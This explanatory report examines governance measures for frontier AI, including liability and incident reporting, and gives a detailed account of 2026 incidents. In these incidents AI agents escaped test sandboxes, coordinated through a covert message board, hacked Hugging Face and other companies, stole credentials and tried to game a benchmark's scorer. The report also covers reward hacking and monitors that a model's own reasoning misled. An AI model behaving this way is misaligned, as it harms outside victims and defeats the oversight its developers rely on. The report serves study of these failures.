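# Governance measures for AI risk: making developers bear the costs, preventing misuse, and detecting rogue AI early

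## What AI rules are asked to do, and the terms they use

AI governance is the set of laws, official guidance, contracts and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. AI bills have little in common beyond the label. Journalists have called both Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and California's *SB 53* (2025) landmark AI laws, but the first addresses biased decisions by automated systems and the second addresses catastrophes involving the most capable models.

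Governments and researchers want rules for the most capable AI systems that make developers bear the risks they impose on others and make it hard for people to use AI to cause harm. They also want the dangerous technologies that AI research makes possible to be governed, and harmful behaviour by an AI system to be detected before it does damage.

The AI systems discussed here are foundation models. Developers train them on much of the text on the internet and then train them further, so that a single model can write software, deal with customers or help a chemist. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. For example, an agent told to book a trip to Lisbon looks up flights, compares them, fills in the forms and pays. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep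 the model away from outside systems.

By late 2026, agents are good enough at computer work that all this matters in practice. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites Stanford University figures that the best models rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on a standard software repair test in a single year. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that a new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In July OpenAI's models used a software flaw to leave their sandbox and then got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic and Meta afterwards disclosed break-ins by their own agents. In October NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies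 responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Among other things, it recommends that developers design security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it and are not compensated. Arthur Pigou analysed the problem in 1920 without using the word. One of his examples was factory smoke, where the owner pays for coal and labour but not for the damage the soot does to the neighbours. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) find the same problem in frontier AI. A company that releases a model which makes cyberattacks cheaper collects the revenue, while the victims bear the losses and pay for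 lawyers and stronger defences. With catastrophic risks, the costs fall on the whole of society and on later generations.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million but carries a one in 100 chance of an accident that costs strangers $20 billion. The expected harm is $200 million, twice the gain. A developer that pays none of it will release the model anyway. If a tax or a court made the developer pay for the harm, it would hold the model back until it had cut the chance of an accident below one in 200, and each tenth of a percentage point it cut would save it an expected $20 million. Economists say an externality is internalised when whoever causes it has to bear its cost.

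In practice, nobody can measure the one-in-100 probability. Faivre and Cen call the probability of a frontier catastrophe inherently speculative, so a government that wanted to tax the risk would not know what rate to set. A model also benefits people who never pay its developer, and Ramakrishnan argues that a developer charged for every harm but not paid for those benefits may withhold useful capabilities. The threat of damages also deters a company only up to the value of its assets, which, as an article in Lawfare points out, could not cover a large enough disaster.

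Competition makes the incentive worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant who argues that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars if they automate the economy, while in the very worst outcome nobody would be left to hold them liable. Each developer therefore has reason to hurry and to spend too little on safety, which the participant describes as "privatized profits but socialized harms". The same expert adds that the staff of every AI company are also exposed to the recklessness of every other. This is one person's reasoning, not a finding of the survey, but it explains why a cautious company might want rules that bind its rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would welcome safety requirements for frontier laboratories.

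### Four tasks, four causes of harm

Money is the natural tool when a careless company causes harm, because the company can compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of an accident. The law has two main rules for when the person who caused the harm must pay. Under negligence, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, like a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. A demolition firm whose explosion cracks a neighbour's wall owes for the wall even if it took every precaution. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, though many legal scholars would prefer something stricter.

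The rules mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The term covers OpenAI but not a start-up that builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's models. Each law sets its own definition. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts roughly five to eight of these larger companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

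Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to thresholds based on computing power. As the frontier advances, a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will later cover small ones. Earlier thresholds also missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to training after the main run. He would regulate companies rather than models. California's law partly addresses his objections. It includes later training in its count of computing operations, applies its revenue test to the company, and requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

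Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause, as when a swindler has a chatbot write to pensioners posing as a grandchild. Because the person at fault is outside the company, damages can push a developer to screen its customers but do not change what the swindler wants. Rules against misuse therefore mainly restrict who may use a capability and who may buy the materials an attack needs. But defenders need the same capabilities, since a model that can help a burglar find a bank's security holes can also help the bank find them. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise policymakers to strengthen the targets of attack where they can, because restrictions invite workarounds, concentrate power in whoever enforces them and take useful tools away from honest people. They make an exception for threats with no workable defence, such as nuclear weapons.

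Access rules also depend on the developer controlling who can use the model. Developers of open-weight models give up that control by publishing the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so anyone can download the model and run it unsupervised. Ball notes that people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer usually cannot monitor what they do. In 2025 he still judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but he warned that this could change with later models.

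A new technology raises a different problem, because the danger can outlast the use of AI that produced it. If a model finds a faster way to break a common form of encryption and somebody publishes the method, suing the developer or closing an account will not make the method disappear. It helps instead to act on the technology itself, by replacing the encryption before attackers are ready or, for something nobody has built yet, by agreeing not to build it.

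In this report, rogue AI means an AI system that takes significant harmful or forbidden actions that nobody instructed. A small example is an agent that a shopkeeper tells to sort invoices and that uses the shopkeeper's password to pay one. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for a case where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. So if a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, and it is not the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident need not harm anyone outside the company or involve hacking; an unauthorised payment is enough. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created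 a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Courts cannot fine a model, and its developer may not know what it has done. Measures for detecting rogue AI early therefore provide information and allow a quick response, such as monitoring, ways to shut an agent down, and duties to report. SB 53 covers both misuse and rogue behaviour in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident may involve expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. These risks need different remedies. Checking customers' identities does not stop an agent from leaving its sandbox, and monitoring a company's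 own agents does not detect a criminal who runs downloaded weights at home.

### When a rule can act

In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) separate two choices that are easy to confuse: which stage of a system's life a rule governs, and when someone checks whether the developer has obeyed it. Their running example is a bank that trains a model to decide who gets a loan.

Before a model is trained, a regulator can forbid certain data or require developers to hold a licence. It has to know which inputs or developers are dangerous without a model to look at. Such rules are coarse. For example, a bank can obey a ban on using applicants' race and still end up with a model that treats applicants unfairly.

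Before release, the regulator can examine the model itself, which Gillis and colleagues consider the most promising option. The regulator can run a model through thousands of trial cases before it is used, which would be impossible with a human loan officer. Testing also lets the regulator judge the bank's conduct rather than its luck, since the number of loans that later go bad depends partly on who applies and on the economy. The regulator needs access to the model, often to the training data as well, and staff who understand both. The trial cases must also resemble real use, which is a reasonable hope for a loan model but a much weaker one for a general-purpose agent, whose customers will think of uses that no tester did.

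While a system is in use, the regulator needs continuous information about what it is doing, and the developer holds nearly all of that information. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer who leads an AI and cybersecurity practice, told the International Bar Association that governments lack both technical expertise and awareness of what happens inside these models. For agents, "use" begins before release. The break-ins of July 2026 happened during companies' own tests, so a rule that applies only once the public gets a model would not have covered them.

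Problems are easiest to detect after they have caused harm, because the damage is visible. A court or regulator still has to trace the cause and, under negligence, work out what precautions the developer took. Victims bear the loss until they win compensation, and Curl and Rozenshtein observe that people without lawyers, or with losses too small to sue over, may never get it. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own models, although society relies on them to discover those risks.

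A regulator can also check compliance later than the stage a rule governs. It might require careful testing before release but inspect the test records only of developers whose models later cause trouble. This saves money under the cost assumptions that Gillis and colleagues make. If looking at outcomes costs *c* per model, a full inspection costs *C*, and a share *p* of models cause trouble, this approach costs *c* + *pC* per model on average, compared with *C* for inspecting every model. With invented figures of $10,000 for *c*, $100,000 for *C* and one in five for *p*, the average is $30,000 instead of $100,000.

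The drawback is that somebody has already suffered the harm that triggers the inspection. A society may accept that for a discriminatory loan model, since a court can order compensation and the bank can correct the model. Curl and Rozenshtein argue for acting earlier where harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy to arrive in time. An engineered pandemic would be irreversible, and an attack on a power grid could be both. Acting earlier also has a drawback, since the regulator must predict the harm and may forbid too much. Curl and Rozenshtein expect an effective system to combine prevention and response. Another Lawfare article, about injury law and frontier AI, gives lawsuits an important but subsidiary role, and its authors would probably choose administrative regulation if they could have only one of the two.

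### The nine cases

The nine cases below include at least one measure or event for each task that is concrete enough to examine in detail. They cover bills and academic proposals as well as laws in force, because most of the measures for some tasks are only proposals.

The Hugging Face breach comes first, as the plainest example of what the rules are meant to prevent. Three cases then cover ways to make developers bear costs: strict liability; insurance, posted capital and immunity for certified developers; and government approval before release. The measures against misuse are limits on who may use models that can hack and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A single case covers technologies that AI research may hasten: new attacks on encryption, and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. The last two cases are about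 detecting rogue AI, through incident-reporting laws in the US states and the European Union and through the US federal guidance of October 2026.

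## The Hugging Face breach: how the warnings were missed

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Nobody had told the agents to leave their sandbox or attack another company. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

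An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not plan to release, did most of the damage. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who later examined the agents' behaviour, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. The trouble had started two months earlier, and people at OpenAI saw parts of it at least three times before the agents reached Hugging Face.

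### The early signs, April to June

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the earliest trace is from 20 April, when an agent wrote a stray file to the server from which agents fetch software packages. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which relied on online documents even though OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access. The agent kept working on the task and tried to get online, but failed. Four days later, another agent that was stuck because it lacked a file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could now communicate through the server.

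OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing this as it happened. Stopping it at this point would have required an automatic check on the agents' chain of thought, the text in which models like these work through a problem. Both agents stated their plans there openly. Ending any run whose task turned out to be broken would also have helped, since both agents were looking for a way around a task they could not do as set.

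OpenAI staff saw the next warning sign more than six weeks before the breach. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents online without permission. Both behaviours were part of the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled an outage in July still did not know about the board or understand its significance. To stop the agents in May, the team would have needed an instruction to report any forbidden internet access to security staff, and somebody with the authority to halt the run. OpenAI says it has since clarified its rules on both points.

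On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym exam gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious traffic in its research network. Responders traced the traffic to the exam and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. It is probably the hardest to excuse, because the responders largely understood what was happening.

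The responders knew the alert of 27 June was real, but they had no rule about what to do with it. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had had this rule and had rated the alert that severe, the run would have stopped two weeks before the intrusion.

### The outage and the restart

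Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage on the package server. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July and found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with the known route closed. OpenAI reported the flaw on 6 July to JFrog, which makes the software, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The responders rebuilt the server quickly, which erased the messages but did not change the research model. That model had been in training during the weeks when the message board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded this sort of improvisation. Stopping the sequence of events at this point would have required keeping the tests off until someone worked out why the agents were behaving this way. The people who had seen the board in May were best placed to help.

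Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, about a day after the restart, and by that evening they had a new message board. This time nobody at OpenAI noticed. The agents turned to Hugging Face on 10 July and got into its production systems on the 11th. By the 13th they had run their own code on 41 of its servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

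### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of the agents' conduct. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

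The outside researchers found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exam's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the exam's answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a public paper about ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag honestly. OpenAI's version of the exam didn't include that check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

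Impossible tasks played a large part in this, as they had in May. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but joined anyway, often reasoning that it would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A few refused, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical" in its chain of thought.

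These figures are approximate. The researchers had AI agents do much of the reading because there was so much text, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose which dates the researchers could examine and had the right to redact their findings. The researchers still stand by their conclusions, and they took no fee.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intruders, using a system in which a language model picks out real threats among routine security alerts. It shut the agents out on 13 July. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had told law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but not whose model the system used. The commercial models it first used to analyse the attack unexpectedly refused the material, because their safeguards could not distinguish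 an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had found its own agents controlling a server without permission. After that discovery, someone could have asked whether the intruder at Hugging Face was also one of OpenAI's agents.

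Meanwhile, the agents were still at work inside OpenAI. At about noon UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's network, and staff began to shut the tests down about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because they were the ones the intruder had stolen.

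OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. California's SB 53 had not required it to report the incident, chiefly because nobody had suffered physical harm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the company had gone about a week without knowing what its agents had done. By the time OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but it wrote "should have" in a shorter summary published the same day.

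### Would the customer safeguards have worked?

OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the behaviour. It found that one of these, a filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests, would have marked the agents' exam work as unsafe. That proves little, because the exam consists of hacking and the filter would presumably have stopped honest attempts as well.

OpenAI's products can use a second model to review risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. When OpenAI repeated the exam with the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. The company also reports that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the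 agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI ran these tests after the event, having improved its monitors with this incident in mind. Nobody outside the company checked the results, since the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. Even if the results are accurate, they reflect badly on OpenAI, which already had reviewing models and chain-of-thought monitors but had not applied them to a test that told highly capable models to hack.

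### The other companies

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company started the review on 23 July, stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three break-ins by the next. The review covered 141,006 test runs. In each of the three cases, Anthropic had told the model that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

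Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

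Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It surfaced in August, when the company was gathering transcripts for METR to investigate. Anthropic reported on 9 September that a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts had then found nothing else as serious.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. A spokesperson quoted in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company that had also supplied the environment for Anthropic's tests. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Willison (2026) notes that Irregular had run that test too, and had been involved in incidents that OpenAI disclosed. Irregular was therefore involved in incidents at four of the largest developers,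 and a rule that binds only developers may not cover a contractor that sets up their test environments.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online in July, after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had intentionally given it internet access. As in Anthropic's own tests, the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. The institute reported the incident on 4 August.

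Developers in these cases were poor at noticing intrusions into other people's systems as they happened. A victim caught the Hugging Face attack. PyPI's automatic checks caught the malicious package, though Anthropic learned of the episode only from its July review. An outside tester brought the UK case to light. Anthropic found all four of its break-ins itself, but in old records and up to seven months late, and it started looking because a competitor had made the news. OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alarms in time to matter on 27 June and 5 July, but both concerned its own network.

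### A security lapse or a sign of bad training?

Many security specialists see the breach as a familiar kind of failure. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones about isolating whatever runs code and monitoring credentials. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes monitoring and governance. The missed alerts and misconfigured sandboxes support this view. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. In an August letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing and containment, as well as disclosure requirements.

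This reading fits some cases better than others. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, where an agent found a previously unknown flaw and got out on its own. OpenAI's sandbox was closed, but the agents broke out of it in May and again after the July repairs.

The other reading is that training had taught the models to behave this way, and OpenAI's records are the best evidence for it. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for success, making similar behaviour more likely. A model can also get the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received full credit. When OpenAI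 reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of their environment as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI found this pattern in a single run, examined with hindsight, and says only that it may have contributed. Still, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend, as of security.

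In July, Anthropic had called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and blamed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the PyPI attack and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger hints made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

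Some of Anthropic's findings point the other way. The company could not find the root cause of the biased reasoning, and the behaviour did not become more common during training. Its prompts did not tell the models which systems were off limits. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, which suggests that clearer instructions would have prevented some of the harm.

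The UK test also counts against a purely technical explanation, because its open connection was deliberate, so a faulty sandbox cannot account for what the model did. It seems that weak isolation and slow responses determined how far the agents got, and that their training had a good deal to do with why they tried. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites outside researchers who also expect that better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat.

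That means a lot depends on monitoring, and Anthropic's test of its new monitors should make OpenAI less confident in its own. Anthropic checked whether the monitors would have caught its first three incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably did. But those that review a model's chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they accepted the model's written conclusion that it was all a simulation.

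## Making developers pay for harm: strict liability

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in, it would probably have to prove negligence by showing that OpenAI failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have kept the agents out. Hugging Face could point to the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff found agents misusing a server and let the test continue, but it knows about that alert only because OpenAI published an account of it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that victims should not need this kind of evidence. He wants courts to treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, so that the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

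Lawyers call these abnormally dangerous activities: they are uncommon, and they can do great harm to others even when the people who carry them out take care. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that courts weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. They think AI could conceivably qualify, because only a few companies develop frontier models and the harm could be unusually large. But courts seldom add new activities to this category, and they usually stop applying strict liability once a dangerous object has left its maker's control, as a published model has. Legislatures may therefore need to pass a statute to establish Weil's rule.

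### What the victim has to prove

Negligence is narrower than it seems, because courts look at how carefully someone acted and generally not at whether the activity was worth its risks. Weil points out that if he ran somebody over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he had been speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil expects that a developer that had done the standard work would owe nothing if a criminal got round the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

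Suppose a developer has taken every standard precaution and still faces a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm. A new, unproven safeguard would halve that chance and cost $2 million. Under negligence, the developer will probably owe nothing with or without it, so the safeguard only costs it money. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the developer $2.5 million in expected damages.

This matters more for AI than for cars because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe. In 2024 Anthropic wrote to California lawmakers who were debating SB 1047, an AI safety bill. It proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that contributed to the catastrophe. In the same letter, Anthropic described AI safety as a young field where best practices were still the subject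 of original research. Weil replies that best practices may then not be good enough, and that the responsible decision may be to hold a model back until they are.

Strict liability would also give developers less reason than negligence does to avoid investigating their own models. A company would be liable for harm whether or not an internal memo showed it knew about the flaw, though a jury might award punitive damages because of the memo.

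### Harm larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages for the harm it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, and precautions costing $200 million a year would cut it by half, or $500 million. But a developer with only $100 billion in assets would leave $900 billion of the damages unpaid, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. The precautions would reduce that loss by $50 million a year, which is less than they cost, so the developer doesn't take them.

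Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but could easily have caused a disaster that nobody could pay for. The added damages would charge the developer for that larger risk. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly and manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer intended this. Compensating the patients would cover their injuries but not the wider danger of using a system that deceives people to reach its goals.

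Now suppose the same cause also leads to 0.3 accidents a year that the developer can afford to pay for, and that the precautions halve their number too. If courts add $3 billion to the damages for each of these accidents, the precautions save the developer another $450 million a year, so it buys them.

| Expected yearly cost | Without precautions | With precautions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
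| Catastrophe, to the developer | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Punitive damages for smaller accidents | $900 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| Developer's total | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

In general, the extra damages for each smaller accident should be *D* = *q*(*H* − *A*)/*n*, where *q* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, *A* is the developer's assets and *n* is the number of smaller accidents a year that the developer can pay for. If the precautions cut both kinds of accident by the same proportion, the formula does not depend on that proportion, so a court does not need to know how well the precautions work.

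The court does need to know *q*, which Faivre and Cen call inherently speculative. It has slightly more evidence than a tax office would, because it can study an actual accident. It also has some room for error, since any award above $1 billion per accident in the example makes the precautions worth buying. But an estimate ten times too high could drive a useful product off the market, because awards of $30 billion each would cost the developer $9 billion a year on average, against an expected harm of $1 billion.

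A harder problem is that the smaller accidents and the catastrophe may have different causes. Suppose a $50 million filter would halve the smaller accidents and leave the chance of catastrophe unchanged. The developer would save $450 million in punitive damages by installing it, and the public would be in almost as much danger as before. Weil himself describes a related danger. If a minor accident reveals that a system's goals are not what its developer intended, people can reprogram it or shut it down. But a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to break free of human control.

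Weil also accepts that his method fails if smaller accidents, which serve as warnings, are rare. He calculates that with 1,000 payable accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. With only ten, they probably will not make developers reduce the most extreme risks. The worked example has 300. If it had ten, the developer would have to pay $90 billion in extra damages for each smaller accident, which is nearly everything it owns.

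Four of the largest developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems in 2026, which is some evidence that warnings are common for one type of risk. Warnings seem less likely for biological weapons, because a criminal who used a model to engineer a pandemic might succeed at the first attempt, without first causing a smaller accident for which a court could award damages. Weil says that if warnings look unlikely, governments may need to approve models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

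American law on punitive damages is another obstacle. Juries normally award them for malice or recklessness, but Weil's argument applies to careful developers too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. If an accident did $20 million of harm, an extra $3 billion would be 150 times the harm. Four years later the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might have more freedom if it made the extra sum a civil penalty paid to the state, although the Constitution also limits excessive fines.

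### Tracing the harm

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault but must still prove that the defendant's model caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Even if she finds out, several companies may have played a part, including the developer, a business that trained the model further and the service that ran it.

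The incidents of 2026 support this. Hugging Face did not at first know whose agents had attacked it. The two organisations that Anthropic told about its models' break-ins had not noticed them, and could not have sued under any liability rule without being told.

If only one victim in four finds out who is responsible for a harm, economists' standard correction is for courts to multiply that victim's damages by four. This gives the developer the right incentive on average, but the other three victims still get nothing, and someone has to estimate how many cases went undetected. Laws that require developers to report incidents seem better, and liability for AI agents probably depends on them.

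### Criminals, customers and open weights

Under negligence law, a product's maker is usually not liable for criminal misuse that it could not have foreseen. AI companies would find it hard to call misuse unforeseeable because they warn about it themselves, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect many courts to let such cases go to a jury. Other courts might refuse, since some have protected gun makers from liability even for misuse they could foresee, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, told US senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse.

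An obvious objection to Weil's plan is that few people hold a gun maker responsible for every murder committed with its guns. He answers that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that stop criminals and leave other users alone. This distinction is reasonable for scams and attempts to make weapons, but weaker for hacking, where an attacker and a defender may ask the model for exactly the same thing.

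Customers also control some of the risk. A hospital that gives an agent the password to every patient's records makes an accident more likely, and it has less reason to be careful if the developer always pays. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) accepts this drawback. It is a model bill, a text that legislators can adopt, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The bill would hold only frontier developers strictly liable, though victims could still sue the businesses and individuals that use their models if those users were negligent. It would also void contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability. The institute argues that developers use such contracts to push the risk onto small businesses with little ability to test or repair a model. The institute's second model bill, on product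 liability (2026), would instead let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together and set each one's share by its contribution to the harm.

Open-weight models are a hard case because the developer has given up control over who uses them. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the developer liable when somebody does harm with the model, even in a modified form. The institute's bill on catastrophic harm would make the developer explicitly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any later use or adaptation. That would be a heavy burden on open release, since the developer would answer for other people's conduct and have no way to correct a mistake. Whether the burden is too heavy depends on how dangerous the model is. Most people would accept it for a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but for a weaker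 model the lost research could outweigh the harm prevented.

Weil admits that liability cannot cover some of the effects of open release. Publishing a strong model can help rivals catch up and can push the leading companies to release new products carelessly. If one of those products hurts somebody, the victim has no realistic claim against the company that published the first model.

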